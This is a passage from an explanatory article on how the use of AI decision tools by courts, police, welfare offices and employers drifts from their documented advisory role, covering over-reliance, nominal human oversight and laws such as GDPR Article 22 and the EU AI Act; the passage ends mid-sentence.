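# How the actual use of AI systems in organizations departs from their documented role

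## What it means for use to depart from a documented role

Courts, welfare offices, police forces and companies use AI systems to inform decisions about people. They usually describe the system's role as advisory, meaning that it produces a score, a match or a draft text, and a person weighs it before deciding. Under the facial recognition policy in St. Louis, for instance, officers should not treat the software's results as the sole basis for any decision. A transit police detective nonetheless built an assault case on one match, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

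### Role, use and drift

A system's *documented role* is the purpose that law, policy, manuals or public statements give it, together with what they require of the person using it. The role is often spread over several documents. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 texts on how people should oversee government algorithms. They ranged from legislation and official guidance to the manuals and court cases surrounding particular risk scores. (A *risk score* is a number or category that estimates how likely an event is, such as reoffending or harm to a child.)

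Tools described as giving advice can have different documented roles, so whether a practice is a departure depends on the local rules. The Orange County Probation Department's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022) instructs the officers who admit arrested youths to trust the tool's outcome and take their questions to a supervisor. Only supervisors and managers may override it. Riley's *Overriding (In)justice* (2024) describes a different rule in Virginia, where the officers who assess defendants before trial may override the tool themselves if they give the court a written reason. An officer who follows every score is therefore doing the job as written in Orange County, but the same habit is harder to classify in Virginia, where officers have discretion but no duty to exercise it.

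*Actual use* is what staff do with the system's output in real cases. *Drift* is a departure of actual use from the documented role that grows or becomes established after deployment. Snook used the word in much the same sense in *Friendly Fire*, his study of how two American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Two years of investigation had found no culprit, and Snook's explanation was "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

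A change in how people use a system is different from what engineers call "model drift", a decline in the system's own performance over time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists model drift among the risks that human oversight is supposed to catch. People can gradually stop checking a system even when its accuracy has not declined.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives one reason to expect use to drift from the documented role. It builds on Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the more a system handles, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the situation when they have to step in. It adds that people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a position paper about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with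 little human direction. It explains how drift could happen but does not measure it in any particular agency.

Some departures exist from the first day of use. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide for places that score arrested children before deciding whether to detain them, describes a common one. A site adopts a scale that assigns children with middling scores to home confinement or day reporting, but it has not yet set up either programme. Staff are reluctant to release a child who scored too high for release, so they often detain the child, and departures from the recommended outcome accumulate. The remedy is to create the missing programme, since staff could not have performed the documented role without it and retraining them would achieve little. To distinguish such a case from drift, in which habits slip over time, an observer needs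 evidence from more than one date, preferably starting at launch.

### Directions of departure

Much of the vocabulary for departures comes from research on automation in general. Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the *use* of automation from its *misuse* (relying on it too much), its *disuse* (neglecting it), and its *abuse* (designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance). Use departs from a documented role in three directions.

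*Over-reliance* means following the output more than the documented role allows, or without the checks it requires. In one report that The Washington Post obtained, police called an uncorroborated facial recognition result a "100% match".

*Disuse* means ignoring an output that the documented role requires staff to consider. In four California counties, officers recommended detaining young people whom the tool would have released, with override rates of 60 percent or higher, according to the R Street Institute's *Why the 'Culture' of Juvenile Justice Needs to Change*. Such rates look like disuse, but they do not show why the officers overrode the tool.

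*Use beyond scope* means using a system for a task or in a place that its documented role does not cover. Police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans on facial recognition by covertly asking neighbouring agencies to run the searches, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry for *Arrested by AI*.

Experimenters often define "over-reliance" by whether the AI's advice was correct rather than by whether the user followed the documented role. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, an Orange County officer who trusts a wrong score has over-relied, even though the manual told the officer to trust it. A detective who skips a required check and turns out to be right has not over-relied, but has still departed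 from the documented role.

Staff may depart from a system's documented role because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners working from a computer's ranked list of possible matches were more likely to declare a false match when the print was near the top. Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. A caseworker with too many files, for example, may skip the checks without particularly trusting the machine.

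*Selective adherence* means following a system's output only when it fits what the user already believes. For example, a caseworker who thinks badly of families from one neighbourhood might accept every high risk score for them and explain away the low ones. Over-reliance and disuse then occur in the same caseload, and the caseworker's overall rate of agreement with the tool may look ordinary.

A person can also use an advisory tool roughly as documented. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who decide individual cases and distinguished those who ignore a tool or defer to it from those who combine it with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing."

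### Overrides that policy asks for

An *override* is a decision that differs from what the system recommended. Some overrides are disuse, but many agencies want some overrides to happen. The Annie E. Casey Foundation explains that a scoring form cannot list every circumstance that may matter in a child's case, so intake workers and their supervisors must use their own judgment. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, calls the professional override an essential part of effective risk classification. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *PaDRAI FAQs*, written for users of that state's juvenile detention tool, also allow professional discretion "when necessary".

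Permission to override usually comes with conditions. In the Casey model, the officer writes the reason on the form, a supervisor signs it, and the agency monitors the number of overrides, because overrides towards detention can multiply until they defeat the purpose of screening. The reason should be specific, such as a recorded threat to harm someone if released. "Minor is a danger to others" is too vague on its own. Virginia's guidelines also ask officers to override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. An officer who overrides within such limits is carrying out the documented role.

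Riley found, however, that Virginia officers could stay under the 15 percent ceiling on overrides by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court instead of recording a formal override. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would go back and change the entries for employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. He sometimes kept the new recommendation, and the case was then recorded as agreement with the tool.

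### Why agreement is a poor measure of oversight

Suppose a tool gives *N* yes/no recommendations, of which *W* are wrong. Staff override *O* of them, and *C* of those overrides fall on wrong recommendations. Two rates follow:

- agreement rate = (*N* − *O*) / *N*, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the recommendation
- detection rate = *C* / *W*, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the person overrides

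Now take two offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations from the same tool, 50 of them wrong. Each office overrides 50 cases.

| | Office A | Office B | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 47 | 0 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 94 | 50 |

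Office A misses 10 of the tool's errors and overturns 10 correct recommendations, so it makes 20 wrong decisions. Office B misses 47 errors and overturns 47 correct recommendations, so it makes 94. The tool alone would have made 50. The two offices have the same agreement rate, so an inspector who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

Suppose a tool makes *W* wrong recommendations and staff override *O* recommendations, and *C* of those overrides are correct. The number of wrong decisions is then the errors staff miss plus the errors they add, (*W* − *C*) + (*O* − *C*), or *W* + *O* − 2*C*. This is smaller than *W* only when *C* is more than half of *O*, so human review improves on the tool only if most overrides are correct. With 50 overrides and 50 wrong recommendations, a 95 percent agreement rate is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 100 wrong decisions.

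Office B's three catches are also about what chance would produce. If its staff had reversed 50 files at random, they would have caught two or three wrong recommendations on average. Yet people in Office B read files, disagree with the system as often as their colleagues in Office A, and presumably sign the same forms. This is *nominal oversight*, review that formally takes place but has little power to catch or correct the system's errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control". In their view, catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work.

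The detection rate is not sufficient by itself either, because an evaluator also has to know how many correct recommendations staff overturned. An office that reversed all 1,000 recommendations would catch every one of the tool's errors but get 950 decisions wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that a high correction rate does not establish that oversight is good, so auditors should read it alongside the reasons for each correction, the time reviewers spent and a review of actual cases.

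Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed measured agreement rates, and they likewise conclude that the measure does not capture whether reliance was appropriate. One reason is that a person who agrees with the tool may have followed it or may have reached the same answer independently. To distinguish these cases, researchers in 20 of the 22 experiments had participants decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. An office that records only final decisions cannot make this distinction.

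The arithmetic assumes that each recommendation is plainly right or wrong and that somebody eventually finds out which, but neither is always true. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. And as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, researchers developed most reliance measures for systems that predict a discrete label. Of the measures it reviews, only "weight of advice" extends even to numerical estimates, by tracking how far people move their own estimate towards the machine's. A drafted report or a page of code may be partly right and partly wrong, and a reviewer may fix only part of it.

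### What each kind of evidence can observe

Implementation research follows a programme from plan to practice, so it is well suited to finding departures that began at launch and the shortages of staff, time or services behind them. Interviews and site visits bring out motives and unofficial workarounds, such as the re-entered answers in Virginia, but they are a poor guide to how often departures occur. Court and agency records let researchers count overrides across whole caseloads and detect drift over the years, though they seldom establish which recommendations were wrong.

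In a laboratory experiment, the researcher usually knows the right answer and can calculate a detection rate directly. These experiments are less realistic, however. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers. Randomised trials inside agencies use real staff and real cases, but often without a known right answer. Arrest files and lawsuits document single cases in detail, including who checked what, but they disproportionately cover cases that went wrong and that somebody contested.

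For general-purpose AI, much of the evidence comes from official disclosures, staff surveys and usage logs. These are the most likely places to find use that nobody approved. Surveys depend on what employees will admit, and a log of requests does not record what a person did with the answer. Auditors can also put wrong outputs in a reviewer's workload to test whether the reviewer catches them, and they know *W* for those cases because they planted the errors.

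## What laws and policies say the person must do

Lawmakers often let an agency use an AI system only if a person reviews the output or has the final say. Laws and policies vary considerably in what that person must do and in how likely it is that anyone could later find out whether they did it.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed up academic and news coverage, and looked for documents that vendors and agencies had published about two controversial kinds of American risk score. Criminal courts and prisons use the first kind. The second is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. Green found 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the two kinds of score. These were not a random sample, so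 the proportions below describe only Green's collection.

Green sorted the documents by the key word in each requirement. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen, including all ten about the American risk scores, stress that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three expectations in them. The reviewer should understand how the system works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output.

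He argues that people cannot reliably do any of this. A restriction on solely automated decisions has no effect where a person already signs off, as is usual in courts and child welfare. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. Twelve of the laws and bills let people request human review after an automated decision, but those people must first learn that they have this right, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

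The policies that rely on discretion assume that officials can tell good recommendations from bad ones. In most of the studies Green cites, people discounted accurate advice and accepted inaccurate advice, and they were usually wrong when they departed from the tool. Requiring "meaningful" review does not solve this problem. Most officials in high-stakes settings already have authority to override the tool, and explanations of its output, which should help reviewers understand it, led people in some experiments to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. A score can also influence people who do not defer to it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a score.

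These findings reflect a mismatch that Green takes from Bainbridge's work on industrial automation. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the tool's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Green's second objection is about accountability: a promise of human review makes a doubtful tool easier to adopt, and lets managers and vendors blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers receive. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it a "second opinion" that staff would review.

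Green would therefore require agencies to justify a tool before deploying it. An agency would first explain in writing why the tool suits the decision. The more a decision depends on individual judgment, and the less trustworthy the tool, the smaller the tool's role should be. If people will work with the tool, developers would test how they use it in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The agency would go ahead only if the tool improved decisions and the reviewers could do the job the policy gave them. It would also plan how to monitor them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then need to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology before city departments may use it. None of the policies in the survey required a test of reviewers before deployment.

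### Whether imperfect review is better than none

Someone could accept most of this evidence and still want a person to review each case. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one safety layer in a larger risk management system, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who misses most errors may still be worth having if the errors they catch are serious and the reviewer's own mistakes are easy to correct.

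The earlier comparison of two offices counted every wrong decision equally, which is why most overrides had to be correct for review to help. Suppose instead that each correct override prevents a harm of size *h* and each mistaken one causes a harm of size *k*. If *C* of *O* overrides are correct, review does more good than harm when

*C* × *h* > (*O* − *C*) × *k*, or equivalently *C*/*O* > *k*/(*h* + *k*).

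When a tool recommends stopping benefit payments, and wrongly stopping a family's benefits is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing them for another month, review helps if more than one override in ten is correct. Office B, with three correct overrides out of 50, would still fail, but it would pass with six.

Some field evidence supports this reply. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors. But the inequality can also make the test harder to pass. When a judge detains a defendant whom the tool would have released, a mistaken override may be the more harmful error. If so, well over half of such overrides must be correct.

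The reply is a good reason to keep reviewers where a tool is already in use, and Green does not propose removing them. It is a weaker reason to adopt a doubtful tool, because the agency could use no tool. In both cases, someone has to find out how many overrides are correct.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is the best known of the "solely" provisions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

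The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement, so it does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, even though a literal reading of the article would allow this. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took the same view of a reviewer who merely rubber-stamps the output. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the advice at the time was that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement between reviewer and system as a sign that the decisions are solely automated, although an agreement rate cannot establish that by itself. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

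In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the way a system is actually used still more important. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data and her score. SCHUFA withheld details of the calculation as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan to almost everyone whose score was too low. The Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

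The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22.

As a result, a supplier's legal position depends partly on how its customers use its product. SCHUFA could call its score advisory in every contract and still be making the decision if lenders followed it. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high refusal rate among people with low scores suggests strong reliance, but a lender might have refused them because its own files showed the same unpaid debts that lowered their scores. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know what else the lender looked at and whether that information ever changed the outcome.

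### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK has since written the regulators' interpretation into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The same test now applies to the police under the provisions of the Data Protection Act 2018 headed *Automated individual decision-making*.

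Failing the test has milder consequences than before. The ICO describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations*. An organisation may let a machine decide, except in some restricted areas, such as decisions that use health data or other sensitive information. It must then tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. An organisation that mistakes nominal oversight for meaningful oversight may provide neither proper review nor these safeguards.

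The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that in automated decision-making (ADM), a reviewer should assess each case before the decision takes effect, consider the data behind it, and have the training and authority to change the result. This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some cases unreviewed. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

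The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes this guidance as a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expects that courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it looked at believed their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to review candidates' scores and choose by hand who went forward. Actual use often differed from this documented role. The evidence indicated that employers were making solely automated decisions, and managers with many applications often seemed unlikely to look at low scorers.

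In one ICO case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classifies those rejections as solely automated, even though a person made the final click. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a proper review, so the legal status of the decision can differ between applicants even when the manager, software and written procedure are the same.

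The ICO does not estimate how many employers worked this way, but it cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 percent of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

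The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the workplaces that use them. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police and border agencies.

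Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, for at least six months in most cases. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

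Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that month's deadline had made urgent. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves the wording of both articles alone and gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
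| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A welfare office that installs a tool in 2027 could therefore run it unchanged until August 2030 without either article applying. During that time, the GDPR still governs the office's decisions about individuals.

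The amendments also loosened a duty already in force. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### State v. Loomis

American law has no general counterpart to Article 22, and courts often set the limits on risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and partly because the scores were based on data about groups.

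The court upheld the sentence and set rules for later cases. A judge may consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, when assessing whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether they can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must also explain which factors other than the score independently support the sentence.

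Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has treated its method as a trade secret, so the weighting of factors is not public
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
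- its developers did not design it for sentencing, but for corrections officials' decisions on matters such as treatment and parole

The last warning is about using COMPAS for a purpose its developers did not build it for. The court permitted such a use, which gave the tool a new documented role.

Green considers the judgment circular. The court praised risk scores for improving decisions, yet upheld this sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. If judges may use a score only to confirm what they would have done anyway, they have no reason to consult it. This objection is strongest for decisions about the length of a prison term. The court did allow a low score to help keep someone out of prison, which changes the outcome, but that is hard to reconcile with its rule that a score may not determine who goes to prison.

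### Which duties leave evidence

A year later, an inspector can check some of these duties from documents, but others concern what a reviewer thought or noticed, which leaves no direct record.

| Duty | What remains afterwards | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons independent of the score (*Loomis*) | Transcript or written decision | Whether the score influenced the sentence anyway |
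| Attach warnings to the score (*Loomis*) | Text in the presentence report | Whether the judge took them into account |
| Record the person's part in each decision (UK draft guidance) | An entry for each case | Whether the reviewer assessed the case or filled in a form |
| Keep automatic logs (AI Act) | Times, inputs and outputs, depending on the system | What the reviewer considered outside the system |
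| Have two people confirm a biometric match (AI Act) | The reviewers' identities in the log | Whether the second person relied on the first |
| Appoint trained overseers with authority (AI Act) | Appointment and training records | Whether they feel free to use the authority |
| Consider the relevant data (UK draft guidance) | Nothing, unless the system logs which files people open | Whether the reviewer did so |
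| Stay aware of automation bias (AI Act) | Nothing | Whether the reviewer was aware of it |

Recorded reasons are useful, but agencies often require them only for overrides, as the Virginia pretrial officers' rules do. An officer who agrees with the tool then writes nothing, so the file has the least information about the cases where over-reliance would occur. To address this gap, guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, advises organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject outputs, and to flag reviewers who routinely agree. Written reasons are also limited because a reviewer can follow the score first and compose them afterwards.

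Logs do not depend on the reviewer's own account. If a manager rejected 40 "red" candidates in two minutes, the timestamps are good evidence that nobody read their answers. A file that stayed open for ten minutes is much weaker evidence that the manager read it, since the manager may have been on the telephone. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for people who learn later that a system played a part in their case, because the organisation may lawfully have deleted the log by then.

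Naming the reviewer lets an investigator question that person and compare their cases with another reviewer's. As Green warns, it also makes it easy to blame the reviewer for a workload or a faulty tool that managers chose. These records are all less useful for establishing whether a reviewer can recognise a wrong output, so an agency would have to test that, for instance with planted errors.

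## Implementation research on plans and practice

Researchers were studying why staff depart from official plans long before agencies bought risk scores. Their theories differ on what causes these departures, how quickly they develop, and whether they do harm. Most of the theories predate modern AI, so applying them to scores and matches requires some inference.

### Who holds the discretion

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have wide discretion over them. They are trained to respond to each person individually but have too many cases to do so. To cope, they invent routines for handling people in bulk. Lipsky's central claim is that the workers' routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended.

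Such routines can seem correct because they limit what workers learn. Lipsky cites observations of legal services lawyers, who interrupted their clients 10.4 times in an average 35-minute interview, while the clients interrupted 3.8 times. Of the lawyers' utterances, 94 percent served to control the topic. A lawyer who asks only about the usual types of case learns little that does not fit them, so clients appear to confirm the types. A caseworker who gathers only the facts used in a risk score would have the same problem, because the file would contain nothing that could contradict the score.

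Lipsky's theory implies that frontline staff will ignore a tool that adds paperwork when they are busy and follow one that lets them close the file. People often read him as predicting only disuse, since workers with discretion can ignore a tool they find unhelpful. But he also lists "rubber-stamping", or accepting someone else's judgment to avoid making one's own, among the ways staff save effort. Both kinds of departure should become more common as caseloads rise.

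Lipsky thought the theory could be tested only by seeing whether common features of the work lead to common behaviour. It would count against the theory if caseworkers and police officers with similar workloads treated similar tools in quite different ways, or if a lasting cut in caseloads left the departures unchanged. A temporary cut would be a poor test, because staff come to think of their routines as the best anyone could do and may keep them for a while after the pressure eases.

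A rule can make one step of a process visible and leave the next hidden. Boston's housing inspectors had to give tenants a copy of the violations they recorded, but not the later report on what action they would take. An inspector could hand over the list, decide against legal action, and leave the tenant believing the visit had achieved something, and a check of the lists alone would have shown full compliance.

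In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue that computerization in some large agencies has moved discretion from frontline workers to the people who design the systems. In one of their two cases, the Dutch system of student grants, officials once had great freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

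The agency began to computerise in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officers with less and less to judge. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications but in practice "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a 1986 law completed the change, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and an official assessed a case only if the student objected.

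In the early 1980s the officers' documented role was to assess the application, so their dependence on the computer counted as over-reliance. After 1986 the same practice broke no rule, because the law had changed to fit it. An auditor in 1987 would have found no gap between the rules and the practice, even though nobody was reviewing most decisions.

The designers now had to decide what vague legal terms meant and turn them into code. An administrative court rejected their version of the rules on travel expenses. When a designer misreads such a rule, the error affects every student it applies to, not just those on one officer's list.

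If Bovens and Zouridis's theory holds for an agency, officers who use the same software should make similar decisions in similar cases, and those decisions should change when designers change the software. Large differences between officers would count against the theory. It is most plausible for centralised agencies that process thousands of cases under "if this, then that" rules. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the theory to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

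Child welfare seems to fit this pattern less well. Deference to the tool was rare among the 13 practitioners whom Snow interviewed in Britain and the United States. The evidence is modest because five of them were not using the tool at the time and the others were describing their own behaviour. Workload and software design can also act together, and a later account of Polish job centres combines four factors.

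### Policies that protect the organisation

Heavy caseloads explain why staff depart from a policy, but not why managers tolerate the departures. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) offer an explanation, arguing that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and technologies because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper, whether or not they make work more efficient. Using an accepted technique, they write, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

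General rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation would work poorly if it enforced all of them and lose support if it openly dropped them. It can avoid the choice by *decoupling*, which means keeping a formal policy for outside audiences while daily work proceeds differently. Staff then sort out the practical problems informally.

Decoupled organisations avoid close inspection because it would expose the difference between their plans and their practice. Meyer and Rowan mention hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates, and public services that avoid data on their effectiveness. Outsiders go along with this, for example when accrediting bodies and government agencies accept credentials without checking them. This need not involve fraud, since people inside the organisation may work hard to make the arrangement function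 and assume that their colleagues are doing the same.

An agency that decoupled its human oversight would appoint reviewers, train them and publish a policy, but it would not find out how many errors the reviewers catch. The gap between policy and practice would exist from the first day rather than develop over time. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations in the same field to have similar formal structures but diverse practices. An inspector could therefore read nearly identical oversight policies from several agencies and learn almost nothing about how oversight works in each one.

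Similar policies across organisations are weak evidence of decoupling on their own, because organisations also copy practices that work. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum criticises earlier researchers for treating similarity as the cause of an idea's spread when it may be a result. A lack of evaluation is also ambiguous, because measuring a detection rate costs money and is not always possible.

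An agency's behavior is more telling when the information is easy to get. For example, its software may already record how long each reviewer keeps a file open. Decoupling is a good explanation if no manager ever looks at those records, but a poor one if managers look, find that reviewers spend ten seconds on each file, and give them fewer files.

### Habits that form around a tool

In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, Orlikowski (2000) starts from what people repeatedly do with a technology, whereas most earlier models started from what its designers had built into it. Users may follow the design, ignore parts of it, work around it or find unplanned uses. Their regular use then shapes how they use it later.

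Her main example is Notes, a program for email and shared discussions. The chief information officer of a large consulting firm, which Orlikowski calls Alpha, bought thousands of copies so that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems separately. The firm's 40 or so technology staff used it much as he had hoped, to discuss technical problems and share solutions. They had a cooperative culture and did not have to bill their time to clients.

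Most of the consultants Orlikowski studied barely used the Notes software. They competed for promotion in a firm where people moved up or left, and many doubted that the software would help them. Their training had taught them which buttons to press but little about how Notes could help in consulting. Orlikowski followed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days after the training. They opened Notes for an average of two minutes a day, usually to check for email, and some of the manuals were still in their shrink-wrap.

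Average use across Alpha would have described neither group. Similarly, an agency's overall agreement rate may hide one team that follows every risk score and another that never opens the tool. If the theory is right, groups with different incentives and knowledge should use the same software differently. Uniform use across such groups would count against it. The theory is harder to refute than the others, though, because it is consistent with over-reliance, disuse and use beyond scope. It is mainly useful as a reason to compare teams.

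Orlikowski also stresses that settled habits can change. People adjust them deliberately, lapse through inattention (by forgetting to attach a safety guard, for example) or improvise a workaround that becomes permanent. Snook used the term *practical drift* for the buildup of such changes in units that depend on one another.

Headquarters writes rules to coordinate several units. In ordinary work, a unit finds some of those rules slow or pointless and takes a shortcut. Nothing goes wrong, so the shortcut becomes normal practice and new staff learn it. Each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules, which does no harm until one unit has to rely on a step that another no longer performs.

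The 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq exposed a gap of this kind. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the day's tasking order had no detailed information about the helicopter flight, so the controller aboard the radar aircraft did not pass any on, and the fighter pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the airspace they had orders to clear. Snook's explanation is distinctive in holding that the gap had grown slowly, which one day's paperwork cannot establish. Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the same accident to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. The two accounts are compatible, since units are unlikely to drift far if someone above them regularly checks what they do.

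The same arrangement could arise with facial recognition. An analyst might send a detective a possible match, assuming the detective will look for other evidence, while the detective assumes the analyst has already verified the face. Both may have had good reasons for dropping a check that seemed redundant.

Drift can begin again after it has been corrected. Baron, an aviation safety consultant, describes an airline whose staff had stopped using its procedures for handing over between shifts. After an accident the airline immediately tried to restore them, but Baron expects organisations to slip again over time. This is a practitioner's judgment without figures, but it suggests that compliance may jump after an accident or audit and then decline. Declining compliance need not mean that people defer more to a system's advice. Judges in Kentucky gradually returned to their earlier habits after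 the state introduced risk scores.

If staff perform a required step less and less often over months or years while the policy, staffing and software stay the same, that would be evidence of practical drift. A sudden drop after a budget cut fits Lipsky's theory better. If staff skipped the step from the first week, they may have lacked the means to perform it, or managers may never have intended them to.

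### Fidelity and adaptation

Health researchers have a more practical reason for studying the gap. When a programme fails, they need to know whether the idea was bad or whether staff never properly carried it out. They call the match between plan and delivery *implementation fidelity*, and they divide it into parts that can fail separately:

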